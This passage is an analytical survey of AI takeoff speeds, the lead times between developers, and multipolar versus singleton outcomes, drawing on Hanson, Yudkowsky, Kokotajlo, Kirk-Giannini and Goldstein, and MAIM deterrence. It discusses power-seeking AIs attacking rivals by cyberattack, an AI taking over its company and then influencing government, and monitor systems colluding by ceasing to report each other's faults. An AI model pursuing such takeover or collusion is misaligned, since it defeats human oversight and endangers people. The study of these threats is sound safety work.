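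Grace (2014) notes in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, that before the crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano questioned whether a small team could grow enough to matter, since a team with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times as productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed that a very fast and unexpected jump in capability could be decisive, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

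### Many small improvements

The best-known dispute about such jumps began in 2008 on a blog that the economist Robin Hanson shared with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local rise in one AI's capability, where "fast" means weeks or hours, according to the definition quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Yudkowsky put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at more than 10%, while Hanson put it below 1%.

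Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use each improved tool to make better tools, which is close to recursive self-improvement. The ideas were right, but the team never became radically productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a technology needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

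Hanson then listed factors that affect how much better the best competitor is than the rest. The gap tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and small when competitors copy each other, follow common standards or buy each other's products. In his reading of history, the gains from farming were shared more widely than those from the rise of humans, and the gains from industry more widely still, mainly because information leaked more easily.

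Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had done little to speed up toolmaking, whereas an AI that improved its own design would create a much stronger feedback loop. He also doubted that AIs could share what they learned. Two AIs of different designs might each form a concept of an apple, but neither could use the other's. Hanson answered that commercial software tends to converge on standards.

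Events have partly supported both sides. Most leading language models are variants of the transformer, and a model can learn from another's written answers even if their internal designs differ. Text has become a common language for AI systems, as Hanson's argument required. But Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, and today's systems were built much more that way than from the hand-built stores of knowledge he preferred. A simple method is easy for rivals to copy, but it also lets one rich company make a lot of progress without a wide community's help.

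### What a six-month lead is worth

If two developers make the same progress but one is six months behind, the leader's advantage in capability depends on how quickly capability grows during those six months.

If capability grows tenfold a year, the leader is always $10^{0.5}$, or about 3.2, times as capable as the follower. If growth accelerates, capability might instead be proportional to

$$\frac{1}{T-t}$$

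where $t$ is the time in months and $T$ is 12 for the leader and 18 for the follower. The ratio between them is then $(18-t)/(12-t)$. For slowing growth, let both developers add the same fixed amount each month, so that the leader's capability is $18+t$ and the follower's is $12+t$.

| Month | Tenfold growth a year | Accelerating growth | Slowing growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
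| 6 | 3.2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 11 | 3.2 | 7 | 1.26 |

In every column, the follower reaches each level exactly six months after the leader. Some limit has to stop the accelerating curve before month 12. Much of the leader's advantage would appear in the last few weeks before that limit, so that advantage is hard to predict from the early months.

If the follower copies the leader, always matching what the leader could do two months before, the ratio falls from 3.2 to about 1.5 under tenfold growth. Under accelerating growth, the month-11 ratio falls from 7 to 3. Copying helps a lot, but under accelerating growth the follower has to copy faster and faster to stay as close. To hold the ratio at 1.5, it could work from a three-month-old copy in month 6 but would need a two-week-old one in month 11.

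### Kokotajlo's argument and its correction

Years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could win even if progress were gradual and spread across many projects. He assumes that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For instance, a fleet of iron steamships could have destroyed the best wooden fleets of a few decades before. With AI, a lead of three years should be enough if everything happens 10 times faster, and about four months if it happens 100 times faster.

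A project could build such a lead by using everyone's public discoveries while keeping its own secret. It would only need more private discoveries than its nearest rival, even if the rest of the world combined produced more. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but secrets leak more from a whole economy than from one company. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that some project would gain the ability to take over.

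Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had made a mistake in this argument by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 300 private ideas and both projects gain about 100 ideas a month, which gives the leader a lead of three months. If progress then becomes ten times as fast, mostly through discoveries that everyone shares, the leader might have 330 private ideas but a lead of only ten days. The lead time needed for domination would also shrink by about the same proportion, so faster progress alone wouldn't bring the leader any closer to domination.

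The correction matters most when discoveries are public. If each project relied only on its own ideas, the time between them would stay fixed, as in the six-month example. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Automating research could raise one company's share, because AI systems don't change jobs and take their knowledge to a competitor, as human researchers can.

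### Attack, defence and lag

A lead matters only if its holder can act before its rivals are ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a contest between two AIs that seek power. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place, and the simplest model has three parameters that matter:

- attack time $A$, how long the leader takes to plan and carry out an attack;
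- defence time $D$, how long the follower takes to prepare a defence;
- lag time $L$, how far the follower is behind.

Both AIs take equally long to become capable of fighting, so that period cancels out. One system is left if

$$A < D + L$$

If the follower is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare, it is ready on day 18. It survives an attack that takes 30 days, but not one that takes 6 days. With a lag of six months, even a defence that needs no preparation comes too late unless the attack takes more than six months.

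Nobody knows the three values, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to use probabilities instead. In one example, a forecaster expects the lag to last months and both attack and defence to take days. The cases in which the attack takes less time than the lag or the defence add up to at least a 92% chance that only one system survives. This result follows almost entirely from the assumption that an attack takes days.

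The model also assumes that the follower starts its defence only when its own AI is ready. In practice, people and weaker AI systems could find and repair weaknesses before then, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend giving defenders this head start. Their estimate of the balance between attack and defence draws on cybersecurity research, where attackers seem to have the advantage when both sides invest little. With more investment, defenders can find most of the weaknesses and may gain the advantage.

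An AI that could win might still choose not to attack. In a fuller version, the leader weighs how much it values winning ($U_{\text{win}}$), failing ($U_{\text{fail}}$) and leaving its rival alone ($U_{\text{none}}$). It attacks if its chance of success $p$ is high enough:

$$p > \frac{U_{\text{none}}-U_{\text{fail}}}{U_{\text{win}}-U_{\text{fail}}}$$

Suppose the leading system values winning at 100 and peace at 60. If a failed attack is worth 50 to it, because little happens to a failed attacker, it attacks whenever its chance of winning is above 20%. If retaliation or lost trade makes a failed attack worth 0, it attacks only when that chance is above 60%.

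More rivals also make a single winner less likely. If the outcomes are independent, an attacker with a 92% chance of beating each of five rivals has about a 66% chance of beating them all. It must also divide its resources among the attacks. If none of the AIs knows which of them is ahead, each has more reason to prepare a defence.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree with Bostrom about whether the shape of the takeoff matters. In their basic model it doesn't, because the outcome depends only on the time between the two AIs. In the table of accelerating growth, that time is always six months, but the leader's advantage in capability rises from 1.5 to 7. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that a good defence holds against any attacker, in which case the leader's greater capability doesn't change the outcome, but Bostrom is right if a more capable attacker can break through a finished defence.

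### Few cycles in a close race

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, the machine learning researcher Beren Millidge (2026) thinks a future with many systems is more likely. Millidge's central condition for a single winner is that a self-improving AI can double its capability in much less time than its lead over its closest competitor. If the lead is $L$ and the doubling time is $d$, the leader is $2^{L/d}$ times as capable as that competitor. For a six-month lead, this gives the following values.

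| Doubling time | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3.6 months (tenfold growth a year) | 3.2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |
| 1 week | about 67 million times |

Yudkowsky's early arguments assumed doublings in seconds or hours, because a computer chip performs billions of operations a second. Millidge replies that a single thought now takes an enormous number of those operations, so language models produce at most a few thousand words or word fragments a second. Training a successor commonly takes three to six months. A leader six months ahead would therefore complete one or two rounds of improvement before its rival began.

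Millidge also argues that the slow supply of chips and power, and diminishing returns to intelligence, would limit how fast a leader could pull away. Developers have had to multiply training resources by a constant factor for each constant reduction in prediction errors.

Some improvements could avoid these delays. A model might learn new skills while running, as people do, without anyone training a replacement. Much of an AI agent is also ordinary software around the model, and developers can change that software in hours. Millidge only weakly doubts that a runaway process would occur, and calls the whole analysis speculative. The case against such a process depends heavily on current training times, which may be a poor guide to how a superintelligence would improve itself.

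Even without a runaway process, a leader could slowly win by growing from a larger base. Millidge expects coalitions to prevent this, as they often do in multiplayer strategy games when one player gets too strong. A leader 3.2 times as capable as each of four equal rivals is weaker than the four together, if their strengths simply add up. Kokotajlo is less sure this would work, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face and is harder to pool than trade. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that the leader would keep an agreement it could profit from breaking. A coalition that succeeded might itself become the single dominant power.

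### How large the gaps are

Current gaps between developers are short enough to make a close race plausible. The order of the leading US companies has changed repeatedly. After April 2024, OpenAI's best model ranged from 1.6 months ahead of the Epoch Capabilities Index trend line to 5.7 months behind it, Google DeepMind's from 0.6 months ahead to 7.2 months behind, and xAI's from 1 month behind to 11.5 months behind. Part of this variation comes from release schedules, since every company falls behind until its next model appears.

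Researchers have focused most on the gap between closed models, which companies run on their own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. This gap is how far behind the leader a developer or state could be if it used an open-weight model instead of training its own. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes the newest comparisons. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

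| Comparison | Measure | Gap in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open behind closed | Epoch index, October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Open behind closed | Epoch index, January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Open behind closed | Artificial Analysis index, June 2026 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| Open behind closed | Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 | Epoch AI |
| Open behind closed | Cybersecurity index, October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
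| Open behind closed | Public benchmarks | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open behind closed | Private benchmarks | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Chinese behind US | Epoch index, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |

Open models do worse on private benchmarks, which suggests that public scores overstate their abilities. The higher figures from autumn 2026 come from narrower tests than the earlier ones, so they don't show that the overall gap has widened.

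The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models in steps, so a follower's score rarely matches an earlier leader's exactly. For example, if the best score was 145 in January and 150 from April, a follower that reaches 146 in July is six months behind the weaker model, three months behind the stronger one, and about five and a half months behind a straight line between the two. Similarly, the four-month gap in the Epoch index corresponds to 8 points, but Epoch AI puts the usual pace of the best models at 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months.

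Sources disagree about whether China is behind. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as finding that the gap has "effectively closed" and that the two countries have traded the lead since early 2025. By March 2026, the top US model was 2.7% ahead. On the Epoch index, by contrast, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Even a 2.7% lead can correspond to a noticeable delay. On an Epoch score of about 150, it would be 4 points, or about three and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. The two indexes use different measures, so this conversion only illustrates the scale.

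If capability grows tenfold a year, a four-month lead makes a system about 2.2 times as capable as the system behind it, and a seven-month lead about 3.8 times. Neither lead looks decisive. If progress accelerates sharply, the same number of months could become a much larger advantage, but we can't tell from today's gaps whether that will happen.

### What widens and narrows them

Theft is the fastest way for a rival to catch up. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, gets its current abilities but still needs chips to run it. Stolen research methods take longer to use but can improve every later model. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warns that China has a clear path to competing unless US laboratories greatly improve their security. Theft may not let a rival catch up immediately,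 though. Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but took four more years to make a bomb.

Rivals can also pay to use a model, collect its answers and train their own model on them, which developers call distillation. This can pass on a lot of skill without revealing how the original works, though it doesn't by itself make the new model better than the original. Hoffman writes in *Paths to singleton* that a leader may profit most by renting out its AI, but customers can then use that AI to build competing systems. A leader could stop selling access and put all its computing power into self-improvement, but it would lose the income that pays for more chips.

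Restrictions on chips work in the other direction. The United States limits exports of advanced AI chips to China, which can slow a follower's growth rather than just delay it. If a leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year and a follower's grows only fourfold, a leader that starts 3.2 times ahead would be 7.9 times ahead a year later. The follower would then need about 18 months to reach the level the leader had at that point, up from 10 months at the start. Smuggling, rented computing power abroad and better domestic chips would all reduce the effect. Money also matters because it affects how fast compute can grow, and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives US private investment in AI as $285.9 billion.

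Published comparisons may miss part of the gap because the leading companies have stronger, unreleased models. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology firm, Epoch thinks the true lag of open models may exceed four months for this reason. If a company uses its best model internally for three months before release, its lead is three months longer than it appears from public scores, unless its rivals hold models back for just as long. Holding models back matters more if AI is speeding up research, because companies would be using their unreleased models for that research.

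### From a lead to power

The leader on benchmarks would gain a decisive strategic advantage only if it could use its lead to control rivals, who may have armies, money and AI systems only a few months older. Millidge considers cyberattack the quickest route, since an AI that got into a competitor's computers could delete the competitor's models or quietly introduce faults. Winning elections or buying up most of the world's chips would probably take longer than the lead lasts. Defenders would also have capable AI, and wouldn't have to work in secret.

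Two guests interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez argue that AI could improve a country's ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces but could hardly make success certain, because nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target. If the enemy had 200 warheads, even a first strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave ten for retaliation. The guests consider an attack on the digital networks between leaders and their weapons more plausible than one on deep bunkers, but it couldn't be rehearsed on the real target either.

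Whoever holds an advantage may also decide not to use it. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence to the US nuclear monopoly after 1945. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, but the United States let its monopoly end. The comparison doesn't show that a future leader would be equally restrained, particularly if it could disable a rival's weapons without killing anyone.

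It also matters who has the lead. According to Kokotajlo's review, Christiano accepted that a major state could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. A company, or an AI that had already taken over the company, wouldn't need to defeat the US government if it could gain influence over the government through lobbying and activism. On this view, the most important gap may be between an AI company and its own government, and no benchmark measures that gap.

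## How several superhuman systems would differ from one

If the leading developer can't disable its rivals, or decides not to, several superhuman systems may coexist. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer in that world than under one dominant system. This is plausible if the systems restrain each other, but rivals can also fight, push each other into a race or make deals at people's expense.

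### Life under one system

A single dominant system would have no equal to go to war with. The system or its owner could ban a dangerous technology everywhere at once. Neither would have to cut corners on safety to stay ahead of a competitor.

The lack of rivals also means nobody could correct the system. According to Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the chance that people would be safe is roughly the chance that the system's goals match theirs. If the system reliably obeys its owner, their safety depends on the owner's goals instead. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could desert, stall or leave the country. An owner whose machines did the fighting and the work wouldn't need their cooperation, and people would have no country outside the owner's control to move to.

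If an elected world government owned the system, courts, auditors and a free press could limit the system's power. These checks would be real, but they would last only while the system obeyed the institutions around it, and no outside power could step in if it stopped. Honest mistakes would also be harder to spot, because nobody elsewhere would be trying a different policy for comparison.

### Rivals as a check

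A rival system of similar ability could notice things that people would miss, such as a hidden software fault or the early stages of an attack. It could warn people and help them resist. But it would have to notice the problem in time and have a reason to warn people, and a warning is of little use if nobody can stop the attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein support their conclusion with a thought experiment in which each new superintelligence has only a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it shares those values, whereas if a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would do better with a tenth of the systems as advocates than with a 10% chance that the only system is on their side.

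If each system has a one in ten chance of sharing humanity's values, people's allies hold a tenth of the power on average, whether there is one system or many. Whether many systems are better than one depends on whether a tenth is enough. If the systems mostly trade and leave each other alone, a tenth of the world's resources could support humanity comfortably. But if the other systems can overpower people's allies, people are almost certain to lose, whereas a single system would have given them one chance in ten. The argument also requires many independent systems, because with only five there is a 59% chance that none shares humanity's values. It takes about fifty to bring that chance below 1%. A million copies of one model would count as one system here, because they would probably share its goals.

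People might also have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in alliances. If two blocs of AI systems held 49% and 48% of the world's power, people with the other 3% could decide which bloc prevailed, but their support would not change the outcome if the blocs held 60% and 37%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could become civilian casualties in a war between AIs. They say the one-time gamble on a single system might be safer if such wars were frequent or long enough.

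### Five systems with a 10% risk each

Now suppose there are five systems and each is probably safe, with a 10% chance of having harmful goals. The table shows the risk of disaster, which depends on how many harmful systems it takes to cause one and whether the systems' goals are independent.

| Harmful systems needed for disaster | Independent goals | Goals that stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
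| One | 41% | 10% |
| Three | 0.9% | 10% |
| All five | 0.001% | 10% |

The chance that at least one of the five systems is harmful is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. The chance that all five are harmful is $0.1^5$, or 0.001%.

If attack is much easier than defence, one harmful system is enough to cause a disaster. For example, it might release a pathogen that spreads before the other four can produce a vaccine. Five independent systems are then about four times as dangerous as one. If a single safe system can protect everyone, a disaster requires all five to be harmful, so five independent systems are 10,000 times as safe as one. The middle row covers a contest that the majority wins.

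Competition could also raise each system's 10% risk, because five developers in a race may each test less carefully than a lone developer would. When the majority wins, five systems are safer than one careful developer's system only if each one's risk stays below about 25%. At 30% each, the risk of disaster is 16%, compared with 10% for the lone developer.

### How alike the systems would be

The systems' goals would be unlikely to be fully independent. Leading models already share the transformer design and much of their training text, and some are trained on a rival model's outputs. If several states built systems on the same open-weight model, those systems would have even more in common.

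Even a little similarity between systems removes most of the benefit of having several. Suppose each of five systems has a 10% chance of being harmful. If their goals are independent, the chance that all five are harmful is 0.001%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a shared cause makes them either all harmful or all safe, and that they are otherwise independent. The chance that all five are harmful rises to about 2%, while the chance that at least one is harmful falls only from 41% to 35%. Anyone who relies on one safe system to protect everyone is therefore relying mainly on the systems being different.

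Systems that behave differently in daily use can still fail in the same way in an emergency. Five owners might retrain the same base model for five purposes, and the resulting systems would compete for customers and find faults in each other's work. But if the base model had a flaw that appeared only in rare circumstances, all five might inherit it and fail at the same moment. Their ordinary disagreements would not reveal the flaw beforehand. An attacker who found one shared weakness could also disable all five.

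If one bad system is enough to cause disaster, similarity between the systems lowers the risk from 41% towards 10%. It also lets developers learn more about the other systems from a safety test of one. But variety is most useful when defence is strong.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might try to prevent a single system from dominating. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that they would sabotage any rival project that came close to dominance. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side would have answered a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. A state would start with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The prospect of this retaliation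 would deter states from seeking a monopoly.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage because the largest data centres are hard to hide underground, the supply of advanced chips is fragile and most AI laboratories have lax security. They argue that states would consider sabotage whether or not anyone endorsed it, and that agreed rules would make it less chaotic.

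Critics object that states wouldn't know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI improves gradually and that a state might conceal a project, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at a large fleet of AIs doing AI research fully autonomously. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that a state could approach this line in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack, and that rivals might have little time to respond once it crossed the line. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided about such red lines. One thought that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it.

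AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that nations probably couldn't observe each other's progress reliably. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR couldn't determine how much AI was contributing to the company's research. A foreign intelligence service would have to answer the same question without that cooperation, and a wrong answer could start a war.

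Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact line. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit by shutting down the power grid. But everyone would notice a grid failure, whereas fully automated AI research might go on for weeks before outsiders knew. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja recommend them. MIRI considers the plan circular, because states would need the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, and inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

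It is also unclear how much sabotage could achieve. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects without stopping either. Sabotage can become mutual when it changes who is ahead. Suppose the leader needs another 12 months to reach superintelligence and the follower needs 18. If sabotage halves the leader's speed, the leader will need 24 months and the follower will be on track to finish first. The former leader then has a strong reason to sabotage the follower.

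This might still keep the two states close together, as MAIM is meant to do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that deterrence would probably slow AI rather than stop it permanently. It warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack, states could threaten each other only with missiles. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Each might also hurry to finish before the other attacked.

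Mazarr, a strategist writing for a project at the research organisation RAND, proposes nearly the opposite policy. The two states would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, disperse and protect their data centres, and prepare society to withstand AI-enabled attacks. Mazarr points out that nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate, not on a constant threat to strike first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues that the United States should build resilience instead of trying to win the race or restrict it.

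Resilience works best if superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects. A reply published below Wildeford and Delaney's article accepts that states would have less reason to attack if the gap between them stayed small. But sharply accelerating progress could widen that gap, and a well-protected leader would then be harder to stop. MIRI would avoid both dangers by setting the limit much earlier, at advanced chip production or the large data centres that AI training needs. Those are easier to monitor, but this limit would delay many of AI's benefits.

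### Competition without a takeover

People could lose control even if states prevented any one system from dominating. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies that adopt software to automate management. Companies that automate less fall behind, and the others begin to trade mainly with each other, too fast for regulators to follow. People receive cheap goods and generous retirement packages, so harm is hard to prove in court. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

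Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same because competition drives each version. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and it doesn't matter much who is in front. Fixing or shutting down one AI system might therefore change little, since another would take over its part. Critch recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as making each system safe.

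If every company's AI faithfully serves its owners, this story leaves unclear why the AIs would let those owners run out of food and water. Caring for people also shouldn't make a company uncompetitive. If one company grows 20% a year and another grows 19.8% because it gives 1% of its profits to people, the first will be only about 9% larger after fifty years.

Supervision may cost much more than generosity. Suppose a board insists on understanding each major decision, and the delays reduce its company's annual growth from 20% to 15%. A rival that starts at the same size and avoids those delays will be more than eight times as large after fifty years. Each board then has a reason to let its AI act alone, even if all the boards would prefer that none did. The AI can follow its instructions faithfully while the owners gradually lose the ability to give informed ones. A binding agreement among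 the boards would solve the problem, which is why Critch's story is mainly about failed cooperation.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this argument to culture and government. Economies and states now serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending and taxes. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to listen to them. If AI did most of the work and taxes on AI profits funded the state, that reason would be much weaker, even if every AI did what its owner asked.

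The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. If they owned a tenth of an economy a hundred times as large as today's, they would have ten times their present wealth, but others would control the remaining nine tenths. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

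Only part of this argument depends on several systems existing. A single system could also do all the work and leave the government with no need for its citizens. But with no rival to keep up with, it wouldn't have to reduce human supervision, and it could work slowly if its goals or its owner's goals favoured that.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these accounts describe a society that slides into disaster without resisting. Jedlička argues that people would organise, strike, vote for restrictions or refuse to use the technology, which could slow or reverse the trend. Kulveit and colleagues do expect some resistance, but they think companies would use their growing wealth to weaken it through politics and culture. Jedlička is right that the slide into disaster is not inevitable, but successful resistance in one country may not be enough if the work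 moves to a country with looser rules, as happens in one of Critch's versions. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially reassuring either, since it includes major social conflict that the mere expectation of superintelligence could set off.

### Why superhuman systems might still fight

Very intelligent systems would have a reason to avoid war, since it destroys things that both sides could have shared. But Clifton argues in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that intelligence may not be enough to prevent costly conflict, meaning conflict where every party would have preferred some other available outcome. Political scientists usually explain such wars by secrets and the risk of broken promises. A system with a hidden weapon may demand a larger share, but proving that the weapon exists would help its rival prepare a defence. A system may also reject a fair deal today because nothing would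 stop the other from breaking it after growing stronger.

Bargaining can fail even when neither side has secrets. Suppose two systems dispute a resource worth 100, and each must take a hard or a soft line without seeing the other's choice. If both take a soft line, each gets 50. If only one takes a hard line, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both take a hard line, they go to war and get nothing. Suppose also that they have no agreed way to decide who yields. The only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy is for each to choose at random, taking a hard line 40% of the time. They then go to war 16% of the time and get 42 each on average, less than the 50 each would get if both took a soft line.

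Making war less destructive seems an obvious improvement, but it can backfire.

| Result of two hard lines | Chance of a clash | Average for each system |
|---|---|---|
| War, worth 0 to each | 16% | 42 |
| A milder clash, worth 20 to each | 44% | 36.7 |
| The milder clash, but both bargain as if it were war | 16% | 45.2 |

In the second row, each system takes more risks because a clash would do less harm, and both end up worse off. In the third row, they commit in advance to bargain exactly as before and to carry out only the milder clash if bargaining fails. Both gain without having to agree on who should yield.

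Researchers call this kind of commitment a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change that leaves every party better off however they would otherwise have played. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how programs that can read each other's code could renegotiate to limit their losses when bargaining fails. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies what becomes possible if the parties can also destroy some of their own resources, pay each other, or sign insurance-like contracts with an outsider.

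AI systems could use these methods more easily than governments could, because an AI system's code can be read. But the methods require commitments that both sides can verify, and a modern neural network doesn't contain a readable statement of what it will do. The methods also protect only the parties to the bargain, so a safe Pareto improvement for two AI systems wouldn't necessarily protect people. Clifton warns that a conflict could be terrible for people and do the AIs very little harm. For example, two systems that kept backups in many places might lose almost nothing in a war that destroyed cities.

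### Agreements that leave people out

Systems that are good at avoiding war may also cooperate too well. *values handshakes* quotes an argument by Scott Alexander that two superintelligences could merge instead of fighting. If both expected the first to have a 60% chance of winning, they could build a successor that gave 60% weight to the first system's goals and 40% to the second's. Both would avoid the damage of a war whose outcome they might be able to predict.

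For people, such a merger would replace several systems with a singleton. The former rivals would no longer expose or resist each other, and the merged system would be stronger than either. Two systems that reliably followed a common plan would have the same effect without combining their hardware, even though they would still look like two systems to an observer.

If several systems merged into one successor, it would take people's interests into account only if one of the original systems already did, or if people had enough power to demand a place in the merger agreement. If five equally strong systems merged and one of them cared about people, the successor would give that system's goals a weight of 20%. That could be enough to keep people alive and comfortable, provided that doing so barely interfered with the other four systems' goals. If none of the five cared about people, the merger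 could be fair to all five systems and still give people nothing.

Mergers may be harder than this suggests. Each system would have to prove its strength and reveal its real goals, and it would gain by exaggerating both. Its goals may also be too entangled with everything else it has learned for anyone to copy them into a successor. Simpler forms of collusion need less trust. For example, two systems assigned to check each other's work could both stop reporting faults. Using systems with different designs and owners should make such collusion less likely. Researchers have begun to test how readily AI agents collude.

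### What people would have to offer

AI systems now depend on people, who own the data centres, repair the power lines, make the laws and can switch the machines off. Most of these advantages would shrink as robots improved and companies delegated more decisions to AI.

People might not be able to live on their wages. If an AI could do a day of someone's work for $1 of electricity and hardware, an employer would have little reason to pay that person more than $1 a day. Some customers would still prefer a human nurse or musician, but those customers would need an income to pay them. In the long run, people's position would depend less on their ability to work than on what they owned and whether anyone respected their ownership.

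There is good reason to think several systems would respect property. They would need rules to trade with each other, and a system that helped seize people's land might expect its own property to be taken next. A weaker system would have a particular interest in defending the rule that the strong may not take what they want. A single dominant system would have no trading partners of similar strength, so it would need such rules less.

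But rules that protect the powerful from each other don't have to protect everyone. European empires often recognised one another's claims to colonies while taking land from the people who lived there. AI systems could likewise agree to respect the property of any party able to defend it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have seized property and revoked human rights before, sometimes within a few years. Those states still depended on people to work and fight, which limited how far they could go.

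If people had neither power nor anything to sell, their treatment would depend on whether the systems cared about them. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed on this important point in the conversation that Patel hosted, and also on how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice. A dominant system that cared about people could protect them without anyone's permission. If there were several systems, one that cared might have to persuade or defeat the others before it could protect people.

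## What happens when many AI agents interact

Arguments about rival superintelligences usually treat each system as a single actor with settled goals. Companies already run hundreds of AI agents at once, which provides some evidence of how such actors behave in practice. A group of agents might be superhuman even if no member is, so broad superhuman ability could arrive before any single model has it. The evidence from these agents is also relevant to whether a thousand of them would act independently or as one.

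### Superhuman groups of ordinary members

The researcher Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that superintelligence may come as a large collection of AI services instead of one machine. Each service would do a limited job, such as translating a contract or designing a circuit, and some would combine other services or develop new ones. Together they could do nearly everything, although no single service would need broad abilities or long-term goals.

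*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), from Google DeepMind, applies a similar idea to AGI, arguing that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that have complementary skills but individually fall short of AGI. Suppose one agent reads legal documents well, another interprets images, and another keeps a file of every correction a customer has made. None of them would pass a test of general ability, but a customer who sends work to the group gets all three skills. A patchwork could therefore cover gaps in individual models' abilities, except where every available model has the same gap.

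Genewein and colleagues also describe collectives of AI agents as one of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence. These collectives could take two forms. A group agent is an organisation that acts as a single decision-maker, such as a fully automated company. An agent economy has no central decision-maker, and prices and auctions direct work to the agents that do it best.

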